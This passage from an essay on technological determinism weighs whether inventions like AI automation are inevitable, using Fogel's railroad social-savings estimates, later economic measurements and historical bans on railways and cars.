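The wheel is an awkward example for the founders of Mechanize, who list it among the things that distant civilisations developed independently. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, points out that the peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. The Maya built a road more than sixty miles long but had no carts. Historians often say this was because there were no animals that could pull a cart. Drago replies that people can push handcarts and wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas.

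A determinist can answer that the wheel was not very useful in those conditions, so a prerequisite was missing. That may well be right, but if anything absent can count as a missing prerequisite after the fact, no case could contradict the theory. Ogburn saw this difficulty a century ago, writing that nobody can fully describe the conditions for an invention and that people call the part they can't describe chance.

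Inventions were also sometimes lost. Drago's examples are a Greek geared device for tracking the heavens, which had no equal in complexity until at least the fourteenth century, and Roman concrete, which builders forgot how to make. *No True Scotland*, an essay on industrial strategy, accepts that recent history may teach more about modern states but objects to excluding surprising cases merely because they are old. Barnett and colleagues can hardly object to the age of these examples, since they use the Aztecs as one of their own.

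Kelly offers the best numbers in favour of convergence. The archaeologist John Troeng had catalogued 53 prehistoric innovations that appeared independently in three regions (Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia with Australia). Kelly and a statistician compared the order in which the innovations appeared in each region and found a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. When they added the Americas, which had 22 of the innovations, the correlation was 0.85. Some of this order is necessary, since nobody can weave cloth before making thread. But rock art also came before sewing in every region, and Kelly knows of no reason why it had to.

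But Troeng's catalogue includes only innovations that arose in all three regions, so the high correlation describes the order in which those innovations appeared. It can't show what proportion of all innovations arose in all three.

Kelly claims less than the founders of Mechanize do. He thinks the general idea of an invention is inevitable, but not its particular form. Some kind of electric light was close to certain by the 1880s, for example, but it did not have to be Thomas Edison's design. Historians have listed 23 people who invented incandescent bulbs before Edison, with different filaments, wires and voltages. The inventor Danny Hillis described the process to Kelly as a funnel. Perhaps 10,000 people think of using electricity for light, a thousand of them imagine a glowing wire in a sealed bulb, a hundred work out the details, ten make one that works, and one gets the world to adopt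 it.

Different designs for the same function can have very different effects. Printers in China had movable type in the eleventh century, but they needed thousands of characters. European printers needed only a few dozen letters, and movable type transformed European publishing in the fifteenth century, partly because of a script adopted long before anyone thought of type.

The dispute about AI is partly about where to draw the line between function and design. Doing some kinds of mental work by machine looks like a general function that many people would have reached. Barnett and colleagues treat the replacement of human workers as equally general. Drago thinks companies could instead build AI that helps people do their jobs, and that such tools would improve quickly because so many individuals would want to buy them. His company, Workshop Labs, sells AI of roughly this kind, and Mechanize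 sells the other. Evidence about lenses, telephones and pottery can't settle this question, because it doesn't show which features of AI belong to the function and which to the design.

### Competition as the driving force

Prerequisites explain why somebody could build a technology, but a determinist also needs a mechanism to explain why whole societies adopt it. The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed one in 2015. He noted that critics mostly use "determinism" as an insult and lump together different claims. Some determinists claim that technology develops by its own logic, while others claim that it shapes society, whatever caused it. A person can hold either view without the other. Chandler (1995) compares the crudest form of determinism, in which technology is the only cause of change, to a simple billiard-ball model.

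Dafoe also thought that the scale of a study affects what its author sees. A historian who follows one laboratory for five years finds quarrels, accidents and choices, while one who follows the world's economies for five centuries finds more powerful engines and bigger cities almost everywhere, and both can be right.

He attributed the long-run pattern to competition, a view he called military-economic adaptationism. Societies are free to choose their technologies, but those that choose weak ones lose wars or trade, or copy their rivals to avoid losing. Japan, for example, had restricted contact with the West for two centuries when American warships arrived in 1853. Its rulers signed treaties they disliked, and within twenty years a new government was building railways and a modern army.

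Competition is a stronger basis for the Mechanize argument than simultaneous invention, but the argument then holds only if competition is intense, the technology gives an advantage quickly, and rivals cannot agree on a limit.

The pressure on a country to adopt a technology depends partly on how much faster the countries that adopt it grow. Suppose two countries start with equal economies. If one grows by 2 per cent a year and the other by 5 per cent, the faster one will be twice as large after about 24 years, which leaves the slower one time to reconsider, copy or negotiate. If the faster one grows by 22 per cent, it will be twice as large in less than four years. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to bring very fast growth, and if they are right, the pressure on any country that abstains will be enormous. If AI adds only a percentage point or two to annual growth, a country could refuse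 some uses of it for a generation and still be rich.

Drago complains that the argument about incentives is unfalsifiable, because whenever a society has held back from a technology, a determinist can conclude that the technology had no decisive advantage. Barnett and colleagues argue this way about cloning. Researchers could still test the claim fairly by asking experts to rate the advantage of many technologies without telling them which ones governments had restrained. Until then, the claim that nobody can stop a decisive technology rests on cases that its supporters chose.

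Nuclear weapons are the best case for the inevitability argument, but they too support a weaker conclusion than its proponents draw. Nine countries have them and more than 180 do not, although many of those could have built them. Some rely on an ally's weapons, and many signed a treaty not to acquire their own. The military advantage was enough to ensure that the weapons exist, but not enough to put them in every country that could afford them.

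The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that the essay also assumes humanity will always be as bad at acting together as it is now. He thinks a civilisation better at coordinating could choose its own path of technological development. The objection is sound, but it offers little reassurance to anyone who expects fully automated economies within ten years, because international institutions have usually taken longer than that to build.

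### Momentum

Technologies also become harder to steer as they age. Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, called this technological momentum. His essay on it appears with a reprint of Heilbroner's in Smith's collection *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994). Hughes studied large systems made up of machines and the companies, laws, skills and habits around them. People can easily shape a young system. Once it has factories, trained staff, lenders and customers, many people have a reason to keep it going, and the system begins to shape the society around it.

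One of his examples is a dam at Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River. The American government began building it in 1918 to power plants that would make nitrates for explosives, but the war ended before it was finished. Nobody proposed tearing it down. Because the dam was already there, politicians looked for another use for it, and they argued about this through the 1920s. In 1933 it passed to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a new public agency that used the dam's electricity to develop the region.

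A system with momentum can look inevitable to people who meet it late. By 1930, American engineers, utilities and bankers were all pushing electricity in the same direction, but in 1885 people were still arguing about whether to use direct or alternating current. Hughes thought momentum could be overcome, and noted that even the American car industry had to change its designs after the oil shocks of the 1970s.

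AI has gained a great deal of momentum since 2022 because chipmakers, builders, lenders and power companies have planned around the spending AI companies have promised. If Hughes is right, AI is hard to steer more because of these commitments than because of anything in the tech tree, which would mean the difficulty came from decisions people made in the past few years.

### Chance, steering and the order of inventions

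Other critics of the Mechanize essay doubt that history follows a single smooth course. *Human agency at stake*, a forum post about the dispute, describes a reply in which a few people and events have most of the influence, so technological histories diverge instead of converging. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov is the sort of person these critics have in mind. On 26 September 1983 his instruments showed incoming American missiles, and he correctly judged that it was a false alarm. If he had judged otherwise, there might have been a nuclear war.

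Petrov's case is a serious objection to any claim that the future of civilisation is fixed, but a weaker one to the claim that the course of invention is fixed. A nuclear war would have set technology back by decades or centuries, but it wouldn't show that survivors who rebuilt their laboratories would have invented different things. Barnett and colleagues could accept that a catastrophe might stop technological development and still maintain that development can follow only one path.

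Drago's best argument is that technological development can be steered. Solar panels were once far too expensive to compete with coal. Governments subsidised them anyway because of worries about the climate, manufacturers learned to make them more cheaply as production grew, and the panels now compete on price. Supporters of this approach call it differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

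Even if cheap solar power was always coming and subsidies changed only the date, as a determinist can argue, the date matters a great deal because the carbon dioxide from the coal that people burned in the meantime stays in the air. Suppose a dangerous technology would arrive in 2035 and a defence against it in 2040, leaving people exposed for five years. If they could delay the danger by three years and bring the defence forward by two, both technologies would still arrive, but people would never be exposed.

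Barnett and colleagues need to deny that differential development is possible, and they assert that humanity will develop technologies in "roughly the same order" whatever it chooses. Their evidence doesn't support a claim that broad. The telescope had to come after the lens because it needs one, but differential development tries to change the order of inventions that don't depend on each other, and prerequisites don't fix that order.

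### Invention, use and approval

People who call a technology inevitable may mean that somebody would have invented it, that most people would eventually have used it, or that everyone ought to welcome it. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

Kelly describes an unusually clean test of the claim about invention. During the Second World War, secrecy kept teams of nuclear scientists apart, and six of them, in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States, independently worked out the same formula for a chain reaction. The world would very likely have had the formula before long in any case. But four of the teams treated it as mere theory. Only two used it in their experiments, and one of those built the bomb.

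Many inventions have waited a long time for users. Asterisk's *The universal tech tree* notes that revolvers date from the 1500s. They became common only in the nineteenth century, when gunmakers had better ignition and could make accurate parts cheaply. Wide use needs buyers, skills and supporting industries, and laws can affect all of these. Whether people would take up AI is now largely settled. An essay from the Hoover Institution says, "The wide use of AI is already a fact," and adds that what AI becomes will depend on the uses people design for it.

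Whether to welcome a technology is a question of value, which the history of aluminium can't answer. Barnett and colleagues argue separately for welcoming full automation, because they think it would bring great wealth and cures that could greatly lengthen billions of lives. Drago replies with Barnett's own earlier estimate that there is roughly a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below what a person needs to survive within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance that they will within 100. The two positions are consistent if people can live on investments or government payments instead of wages, as the founders of Mechanize expect. But then the case for welcoming full automation depends on who owns the machines and how governments tax them, and nobody claims that those things are inevitable.

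The claim that choices matter little is also in tension with the advice to hurry. On the founders' own argument, cures that arrive ten years sooner would save many lives, so the timing of AI matters enormously, and it must matter for the harms as well. *Water Above the Ocean* makes this point against them, though it largely accepts technological determinism. It argues that faster progress gives society less time to adapt, and that people who choose to speed it up should defend that choice openly. It also compares how British colonies became independent. The empire was bound to end, but Canada separated gradually, while the partition of India killed hundreds of thousands of people.

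### Inevitability as a self-fulfilling claim

Merton, who did much to advance the idea of inevitable discovery, also coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. His example was a sound bank that fails because depositors hear it will fail and rush to withdraw their money. A belief that nobody can stop a technology could fulfill itself in the same way.

Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to build a risky system. If both hold back, each gets 10. If both build, each gets 8. If only one builds, it gets 9 and the other gets nothing. Both would be better off if both held back. But a company that thinks its rival will hold back with probability $p$ expects $10p$ from holding back and $9p + 8(1 - p)$ from building, so holding back is better only when $p$ is above 8/9, or about 89 per cent. A company that is 80 per cent sure of its rival's restraint will still build, so even a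 little talk of inevitability can create enough doubt to make both companies build.

Now suppose building alone is worth 15. Each company then does better by building, no matter what its rival does, so changing their beliefs about each other would not change their choices. Barnett and colleagues think AI is like this because the advantage of building alone is so large. Their critics tend to assume AI resembles the earlier case. Which view is right depends on the size of that advantage, which companies and governments can also change through penalties for building or agreements that make it easier to check on rivals.

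Some critics regard talk of inevitability mainly as rhetoric. Dotson (2015) treats technological determinism as a political mentality that makes citizens see certain technologies as unavoidable, which leaves fewer decisions to voters. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* takes up an argument by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that belief in determinism has consequences whether or not it is true.

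Drago calls inevitability the most effective recruiting tactic of companies like Mechanize, and the essay does end with an advertisement for software engineers. He thinks this undermines the claim, since nobody needs to recruit for something that is bound to happen. That is unfair to the essay, which argues only that the outcome is fixed and openly favors reaching it sooner. A company also has an ordinary reason to hurry, since it wants to earn the profits before its competitors do. His stronger point is that the incentives do not excuse anyone, so an engineer who believes that others would do the same work is still responsible for doing it.

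Pessimists also talk about technology as inevitable. *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* defines determinism as the belief that if one thing happens, a particular outcome, good or bad, must follow. Someone who is certain that AI will destroy all jobs, whatever governments do, shares this belief with the founders of Mechanize, and is just as likely to conclude that there is no point in trying to change AI's course.

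## Measuring how much a technology mattered

Even if somebody was bound to build railways, a country that got them ten years late would have lost something. Since about 1960, economists have tried to measure what railways were worth, mostly to America in 1890. Their estimates range from about 2 per cent of national income to more than 25 per cent.

### Social savings

Social savings are the extra cost a society would bear if it did the same work without a given technology. As a share of national income, the formula is

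$$S = \frac{(c_0 - c_1) \times Q}{Y}$$

where $c_0$ is the cost of moving a ton of goods the old way, $c_1$ is the cost by rail, $Q$ is the number of tons that the railways carried, and $Y$ is national income.

Suppose a country with an income of $1 billion sends 10 million tons a year by rail at $2 a ton, and boats would have cost $5 a ton. The social saving is $30 million, or 3 per cent of income. The method also works outside transport. In *Social savings*, Leunig (2010) applied it to Ford's production line, which cut the price of a Model T by $786 (in 1916 money) between 1909 and 1916. Ford sold 577,036 cars in 1916, so the saving that year was $453 million, about 1 per cent of American income.

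The formula uses the difference in cost because a technology can replace its rivals without mattering much. Robert Fogel (1962), in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, imagined a Chicago merchant who earned nine cents on each 90-cent bushel of wheat sent east. If sending the bushel by rail cost two cents less than sending it by boat, the merchant's profit would rise by 22 per cent, giving every merchant in the city a strong reason to switch. Yet a saving of two cents a bushel on all the wheat shipped between the regions in 1890 came to only $3.3 million, in an economy of $12 billion.

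### America without railroads in 1890

Before Fogel, most historians thought the railroads' victory over the canals proved that American growth had depended on railroads. The economist W. W. Rostow, known for his theory of how economies "take off", called their influence "decisive". According to Lance Davis, who reviewed Fogel's work decades later, few economic historians doubted this before 1960, and Fogel himself expected to confirm it.

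Fogel began with the food that the Midwest sent to cities in the East and South, and asked what moving it between the same places would have cost without trains. He studied 1890 because railroads had grown more efficient in every decade since 1850, so if they saved little that year, they must have saved little before.

Moving a ton one mile cost about 25 cents by wagon and less than one cent by train. If wagons had been the only alternative to trains, moving 12.7 million tons of wheat and corn 900 miles would have cost about $2.9 billion more. Adding livestock and the upkeep of roads raised Fogel's estimate of the saving from railroads to roughly $4 billion, more than a third of national income.

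All the big Midwestern markets stood on a lake or a navigable river. Of the 43 most important cities that received food from these markets, 39 were on waterways that boats still used or had used before the railroads came. Boat freight between Chicago and New York cost about a quarter as much per ton-mile as rail, so on freight charges alone the country would have saved money by giving up trains. Fogel then added the costs that boat rates left out.

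| Extra cost of using water instead of rail, 1890 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Freight charges | −38 |
| Cargo lost on the way | 6 |
| Moving cargo from one boat to another | 16 |
| Larger stocks of food in the cities | 48 |
| Wagons to cities away from water | 20 |
| Building costs of waterways that taxpayers had covered | 18 |
| Total | 70 |

The largest item put a dollar figure on objections that had seemed unanswerable: ice closed the northern waterways for about five months a year, and boats were slow. He allowed an extra month for the slowness, so eastern cities could have coped by holding an extra half-year's supply, worth about $297 million. Interest on that stock at 6 per cent would have cost $18 million a year, and storage another $30 million.

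The total was about 0.6 per cent of national income. Even if the railroads had carried all this food for nothing, Fogel calculated, the saving would have risen only to 1.3 per cent. (His figures are softer than they look. He proposed a mathematical model to find the cheapest route for every shipment, but Davis points out that he never solved it and used what he assumed the answer would be.)

In his 1964 book on the railroads, Fogel added the shorter trips from farms to those Midwestern markets. Trains mattered more on these trips because they mostly replaced wagons. Fogel assumed that, without railroads, farming would have ended on all land more than 40 miles from navigable water. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, report that he estimated the lost rent on that land at $154 million a year and the extra cost of wagons on the remaining land at $94 million.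 Including the long-distance trade, the total was $321 million, or 2.7 per cent of income.

He thought Americans would have adapted to a lack of railroads. Using detailed terrain maps, he laid out 37 new canals, totaling 5,000 miles, that he judged would have covered their costs. With these canals and some better roads, the saving from railroads on shipping farm products dropped to about 1.8 per cent of income. His upper limit for all freight, including coal and manufactures but not passengers, was 4.7 per cent.

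According to Davis, Fogel concluded in the book that without railroads America would have taken until 31 March 1890 to reach the income it had on 1 January. The three-month figure goes back to a footnote in the 1962 article, which treats a 1 per cent loss as about three months of growth. At that rate, a 4.7 per cent loss would mean a delay of about 14 months, still much shorter than readers of Rostow would have guessed.

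Railroads also bought goods such as iron for rails, and these purchases might have built up American industry whatever happened to freight costs. Fogel found that between 1840 and 1860 railroads accounted for about 17 per cent of the growth in iron output, making them about as important to the iron industry as stove makers, and for less than 3 per cent of the change in manufacturing as a whole.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (1993) on Fogel's Nobel prize in economics concluded from his book that many small technical changes drive growth more than a few great innovations do. One technology is limited evidence for such a general claim, though Fogel had picked the one that seemed the strongest counterexample.

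### The objections and Fogel's replies

One objection made Fogel's figure look too high. He assumed that people would have shipped exactly as much by boat and wagon as they did by rail, but when a price rises people buy less. If a doubling of the price halves the amount people buy, and the old price was $r$ times the new one, the true benefit is only this share of the social saving:

$$\frac{\ln r}{r - 1}$$

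If people spend the same total on a service whatever its price, the true gain is 69 per cent of the method's estimate when the old price was twice the new one, and 26 per cent when it was ten times the new one. The method therefore exaggerates most for the inventions that cut prices most. The economists Hayden Boyd and Gary Walton made this criticism about passenger travel, and Fogel accepted it. He estimated that correcting for it would cut his farm figure by 28 per cent. The correction strengthened his case, because he was arguing that railroads were dispensable even on assumptions that favoured them.

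Other critics argued that the figure was too low. Peter McClelland, another economic historian, objected that Fogel had used prices in place of costs. If the railroads charged more than it cost them to carry freight, they saved society more than Fogel had estimated. Fogel answered in *Notes on the Social Saving Controversy* (1979) that correcting for this would raise his farm figure only from 1.78 to 1.93 per cent of income. Doubling the cost of building his imaginary canals would have raised it from 1.8 to 1.9 per cent.

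McClelland also doubted that boats could have carried so much more freight at the same price. Fogel had already looked at the most likely bottleneck, the Erie Canal. It carried 3.2 million tons in 1890 and could have carried 10 million, but without railroads it might have needed to carry as much as 13 million. The larger canal that New York State later built could easily have carried that much.

A harder objection came from Paul David, the historian of the dynamo, who pointed out that cheap freight changes the businesses that use it. Leunig gives the example of Sears, whose 1897 mail-order catalogue offered perhaps 40,000 products. A firm that sells to the whole country can buy and manufacture on a huge scale, which lowers its costs in ways that don't appear in freight bills. David thought such gains might be ten times the social saving, but he named no industry where they had occurred. Fogel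 himself suggested Bessemer steel. Without orders from the railroads, America might have had only open-hearth steel, which smaller firms made at a higher cost. Fogel estimated the gain from having the cheaper steel at no more than $7 million, or 0.06 per cent of income.

Railways also influence where firms locate, and firms can become more productive by being close to one another. Nicholas Crafts and Abay Mulatu measured this effect for Britain in 1911 and found it small, because canals had already given firms much of the same freedom to choose where to locate. But the social-savings method can't show how transport helped move a country from farming to industry, because it treats the work people do as fixed.

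Even people who accepted the method disagreed about the answer. Albert Fishlow, who studied the same railroads at the same time, put the saving for 1890 at about double Fogel's estimate. He found that the main trunk lines provided only 8 per cent of the total saving. They were the busiest railroads in the country, but they ran where canals already did, and the valuable lines were those that replaced wagons.

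The same pattern partly holds between countries. Leunig cites estimates of about 4 per cent of income for freight in Britain in 1865, against 20 to 40 per cent around 1910 in Mexico and Brazil, which had few canals. But the estimates for Russia and Colombia are below 5 per cent, and the one for China in 1933 is 0.5 per cent. Perhaps those countries had built too few lines, or their lines carried too little freight.

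### Market access

Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck wanted to measure the value of the railroads without guessing how far a farmer could profitably drive a wagon. Simply comparing counties that got a railroad with those that didn't can greatly overstate the national gain, because some of the difference may be trade that the railroad drew away from the county next door.

They worked instead with each county's market access, a measure of how cheaply it could trade with everyone else. In its simplified form, the access of county $o$ is

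$$MA_o = \sum_d \tau_{od}^{-\theta} N_d$$

where $N_d$ is the population of another county $d$, and $\tau_{od}$ is the cost of goods on arrival there relative to their cost at home. The exponent $\theta$ reflects how sharply trade drops as shipping becomes dearer. If $\theta$ were 4 and a railroad cut the addition for shipping from 50 to 25 per cent, the other county would count for about twice as much, because 1.25 to the power −4 is 0.41 and 1.5 to the power −4 is 0.20.

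Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck built a digital map of U.S. railroads and waterways and found the cheapest freight route between each pair of counties in 1870 and 1890. A railroad hundreds of miles away could change a county's access to markets, so they could separate the effect of access from whatever had attracted railroad builders to the county. They measured how much farmland rose in value when access improved, and used the result to estimate what the land would have been worth without railroads.

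Donaldson and Hornbeck's final version (2016) puts the loss at 60 per cent of the value of American farmland, slightly less than the 64 per cent in the draft. All the country's farmland yielded only about 5.35 per cent of national income a year, so the loss amounts to about 3.2 per cent of national income, not much more than Fogel's 2.7 per cent.

They disagreed with Fogel much more about his canals. In the 2013 draft, the canals made up for only 13 per cent of the loss, and better country roads made up for about 20 per cent. Fogel had asked whether a canal would bring a farm within 40 miles of cheap transport. But by 1890 farmers hauled their crops only about 10 miles on average to a railroad, and no plausible set of canals could have come that close to as many farms.

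### Gains outside the freight bill

Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, returned to David's point that cheap freight makes other businesses grow. In county census figures on manufacturing, they found that producers typically spent about $80 on materials, labour and capital for every $100 of goods they sold. Economists expect competition to close such a gap, but it can persist where firms have little competition or can't borrow enough to expand.

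The gap matters when such a business grows. If cheaper freight lets a factory double its sales at the same price, it spends another $80 and sells another $100 of goods. The extra $20 is a gain to the country that would not have existed without railroads, because the factory would have stayed small. Neither the freight bill nor the price of farmland includes this gain.

They estimated that without railroads American productivity in 1890, meaning the value of output minus the cost of producing it, would have been lower by the equivalent of 26.7 per cent of national income. This assumes that people would have gone elsewhere until the remaining workers were as well off as they were with railroads, which in their model leaves the country with 66 per cent fewer people. If the population is held at its actual level, the loss is 5.5 per cent. Adding Fogel's freight savings to this smaller loss gives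 a total of about 8 per cent.

The larger figure is a loss to the United States. It overstates the loss to the world, since most of the missing Americans would have been working in Europe. A more moderate version removes only immigrants and their American-born white children, about a third of the population, and gives a loss of 14 per cent. All these results also depend on farms having had the same gap between spending and sales as factories. When Hornbeck and Rotemberg assume that only manufacturing had this gap, the 26.7 per cent figure falls to 16.5 per cent.

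### Why the answers differ

| Estimate for American railroads in 1890 | What people use instead | What the estimate counts | Loss, share of national income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogel, long-distance food | Wagons only | Freight costs | More than a third |
| Fogel, long-distance food | Boats and wagons | Freight costs | 0.6% |
| Fogel, all farm products | Boats and wagons | Freight costs and lost land | 2.7% |
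| Fogel, all farm products | Also new canals and better roads | Freight costs and lost land | 1.8% |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck | Boats and wagons | Farmland values | 3.2% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, same population | Boats and wagons | Output lost outside transport | 5.5% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, smaller population | Boats and wagons | Output lost outside transport | 26.7% |

Fogel's own estimates depend most on the choice of substitute. Without railroads, the loss on long-distance food shipments is about $4 billion if only wagons replace them, but $70 million if boats can be used too. Boats could therefore have provided more than 98 per cent of the railroads' benefit to that trade.

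Fogel's estimate differs from Hornbeck and Rotemberg's mainly because they count different things. Fogel thought that holding the volume of freight fixed gave him an upper limit on the loss, because people who can adjust lose less than people who can't. That is right if every business is already the size it should be. But if businesses are too small, the shrinking that Fogel regarded as a harmless adjustment is the largest loss, and his figure is no longer an upper limit.

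The census figures do have a gap, so a total of about 8 per cent is probably a better estimate than 2.7 per cent of what the country would have lost without railroads if its population had stayed the same. The 26.7 per cent estimate depends on a guess about migration that nobody can check. None of these results supports the older view that growth would have been impossible without railroads, since even the largest equals about 12 years of productivity growth at the rate American manufacturing achieved in that period.

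### A rule for an early stop

These studies remove a technology for good, while a ban or a bust usually postpones it. The cost of a postponement is roughly

$$\text{loss} = \text{yearly benefit} \times \text{share no substitute replaces} \times \text{years of delay}$$

Suppose a technology would add 5 per cent to national income each year. If substitutes can do 40 per cent of its work, leaving 60 per cent unreplaced, and a ban delays it by 15 years, the loss is 0.05 × 0.6 × 15 = 0.45, or 45 per cent of one year's income. If substitutes can do 80 per cent of its work and the delay lasts one year, the loss is 0.05 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.01, or 1 per cent of one year's income. The first loss is 45 times the second, even though the technology is the same and equally certain to arrive in both cases.

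Fogel's percentages already exclude the benefits that boats and wagons could have provided. A calculation that uses one of them as the yearly benefit should therefore set the unreplaced share at 100 per cent, because a lower share would subtract those benefits twice.

The rule gives a rough estimate for the British Railway Mania, which brought about 4,200 miles of line into service at least six years early. Those lines made up a little under two-thirds of the network in 1850. If they provided the same share of a freight saving of about 4 per cent of national income, having them six years early was worth about 15 per cent of one year's national income. That is probably too high for freight, because the 4 per cent is for 1865, when railways carried far more goods, and because some of the new lines duplicated others. But the estimate leaves out passengers, a large part of the business.

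Stopping a technology in its infancy delays its later benefits as well as its early ones, so the loss can be large even if hardly anyone uses the technology yet. Steam engines were still worth only about 0.2 per cent of British income in 1800, by one estimate that Leunig cites. Suppose a technology's benefit would grow by one point a year, from 1 per cent of income in its first year to 5 per cent in its fifth, and then stay there. If it starts two years late, the yearly losses are 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1 per cent of income, which add up to 10. This equals 5 per cent times two years, so the figure to put into the rule is the benefit once the technology is fully in use. Most of the loss comes after the stop has ended, when few people would connect it to the stop.

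A delay can be much shorter than the stop that causes it. If one country bans a line of research for ten years while others continue, its firms may be able to buy the result soon after the ban ends. Simultaneous invention shortens delays because when several teams are close to the same result, removing one team delays it by months. By contrast, nobody rediscovered Mendel's laws of heredity for 35 years.

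Hornbeck and Rotemberg also estimated the effect of stopping railroad building partway. Productivity in 1890 would have been 2.6 per cent lower with only the lines that existed in 1880, and 9.9 per cent lower with only those of 1870. If each loss had built up evenly from zero, the ten-year stop would have cost about 13 per cent of a year's income by 1890 and the twenty-year stop about 99 per cent. The longer stop would have cost more than seven times as much, partly because the lines built in the 1870s were worth more than those built in the 1880s. Under the rule, the loss grows only in proportion to the length of the stop, so the rule is least reliable for a technology that is still spreading quickly.

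### What the rule leaves out

The rule counts only benefits, but stopping a technology also prevents harm. If the technology in the 15-year example caused more damage than its substitutes, by 1 per cent of income a year, the net loss from stopping it would fall from 45 to 30 per cent of a year's income. If the extra damage were above 3 per cent a year, stopping it would be a net gain.

Rare disasters are harder to account for. Suppose a technology carries a one-in-200 chance each year of a disaster that would cost two years' income. The average harm is 1 per cent of income a year, the same as in the example above. But about 93 per cent of 15-year stops would have prevented no disaster, and people looking back would see only what they had lost by stopping.

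A national total also doesn't show who bears the losses. Fogel estimated that without railroads, three-quarters of the fall in land values would have been in Illinois, Iowa, Nebraska and Kansas. A national loss of 2 or 3 per cent would have ruined many farmers there, while merchants in river towns might have done better.

The share of a technology's benefit that no substitute replaces can shrink during a long stop, because people have more reason to improve the substitutes. Fogel's extra canals are an example. Inventors might also have worked harder on motor trucks without railroads, but there is some reason to doubt it. In Donaldson and Hornbeck's draft, better country roads would have been worth nearly as much with railroads as without them, so railroads probably weren't discouraging improvements to roads, or perhaps even to trucks.

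Finally, the rule assumes that a delayed technology is the same one that would have arrived earlier, but a delay can give a different version time to become dominant.

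## Technologies that were banned or stopped early

Some governments have kept a technology out, or removed it, while their neighbours went on using it. These cases are closer to an experiment than Fogel's calculation for an imagined America without railroads. Historians can find out who stopped the technology, what people used instead, how long the stoppage lasted and why it ended.

Many of the cases are examples of restraint, in which people decide not to develop or use a technology they could pursue. In a failure, people drop a technology because it works badly or costs too much. It is often hard to tell afterwards which of the two happened.

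### The Woosung railway

In the winter of 1872–73 the American vice-consul in Shanghai began acquiring a strip of land from the city to Woosung, where Shanghai's river joins the Yangtze. The Woosung Road Company, led by the British trading firm Jardine, Matheson, took over the project. Despite its name, the company laid rails, and it did so without the Chinese government's permission. Trains began carrying passengers on 3 July 1876 and reached Woosung, about nine miles away, on 1 December.

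The line was popular. It carried 187,876 passengers in about a year, and some residents signed a petition to keep it. But in October 1876 China's Qing government had agreed to buy it for 285,000 taels of silver, payable in three instalments over the following year. The government took possession in October 1877, and the regional viceroy, Shen Baozhen, had workers take the railway apart. A plan to reuse the equipment at coal mines in Taiwan failed, and the rails rusted on the shore.

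The Chinese government objected mainly to the railway's foreign ownership. Even officials who wanted railways insisted that China should control them, and British diplomats spoke openly of treating Woosung as part of the foreign port at Shanghai. There were other good reasons to object. A local man had fraudulently sold public land to the company, and a train had killed someone in the first month of service. Some opponents also complained that straight tracks brought bad feng shui, and foreign residents of Shanghai treated the episode as proof of Chinese backwardness.

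A new line under Chinese control opened on almost the same route on 1 September 1898, so Woosung went without trains for 21 years. China as a whole waited about four years for its next railway, which a coal company opened at Tangshan, in the north, in 1881. Yet in the mid-1890s the country still had only a few hundred miles of track, while Japan, a far smaller country, had about two thousand. Shen's demolition of nine miles cannot explain that gap. The suspicion that led to it can explain more, because other officials shared it, and many of them changed their minds only after Japan defeated China in 1895.

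### Cars in Prince Edward Island and Graubünden

The legislature of Prince Edward Island, Canada's smallest province, unanimously banned cars on 26 March 1908. The island had seven cars, while the other eight provinces had 3,033 that year, according to an old official yearbook held by Statistics Canada. Farmers complained that cars frightened their horses, which made it dangerous to take goods to market or go to church. In 1913 the government tried to allow cars on three days a week, excluding the market days, the shopping day and Sunday. It then let the island's school districts vote on the change, and newspapers estimated that more than 90 per cent of voters wanted the full ban back.

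As a result, some districts admitted cars and others did not, so a motorist might drive through one district and hire horses to tow the car through the next. During the First World War the authorities used cars for recruiting and other military errands, and islanders got used to them. Mass production was also making cars cheap enough for ordinary families. The province lifted the last restrictions in 1919, 11 years after the ban began.

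Prince Edward Island was the only province or state in North America to ban the car. Some smaller places also did, although Library and Archives Canada describes the island as the only place in North America that banned it. Bermuda banned cars in 1908 and admitted them in 1946. Mackinac Island, a resort in Michigan, banned them in 1898 and still does. Stewart (1978), in *The Island Meets the Auto*, asks whether the Prince Edward Island ban was ludicrous, as some historians had implied, or a logical response to local conditions. The second answer is easier to defend, because in 1908 almost nobody on the island owned a car, and everybody else had to share the road with those who did.

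Graubünden, a large and thinly populated Swiss canton in the Alps, resisted cars for longer. Its government banned them from all its roads in August 1900, after complaints about speed, noise and smell. The roads were gravel, and local communities had to maintain them. In *Graubünden’s hairpin turn from car-free to four-wheel drive* (Steiner, 2025), the historian Simon Bundi says people doubted that so few taxpayers could pay for roads fit for cars. The canton had also just invested heavily in a railway, which didn't want the competition. According to Swissinfo's *The Swiss canton where cars had to be pulled by horses*, drivers who reached the border had to switch off the engine and let horses or oxen pull the car.

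In October 1907 the voters, all of them men, emphatically confirmed the ban. Accounts differ on the total number of votes. Landwehr (2024), in *Graubünden*, counts nine cantonal votes, Swissinfo counts ten, and Zwischengas' *Das Jahrhundert des Automobils* counts seven popular initiatives. Voters approved a trial opening of some roads in June 1923, according to a government notice from the time that Zwischengas reproduces, so Swissinfo can't be quite right that they rejected every relaxation before 1925. The trial expired at the end of 1924, and the full ban returned for less than six months.

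The war weakened this ban too, because horses became scarce and lorries had to carry supplies. The federal post office was not bound by the canton's rules, and on 15 June 1919 it started a motor bus between Reichenau and Flims. The bus cut the journey by two hours and 50 minutes, Landwehr reports, and carried people who could never have bought a car. Resorts that had advertised their quiet began to fear that tourists would go elsewhere. On 21 June 1925, 52 per cent of voters chose to lift the ban. Some people suspected the government of picking a date when many farmers, who mostly opposed cars, were in the high pastures.

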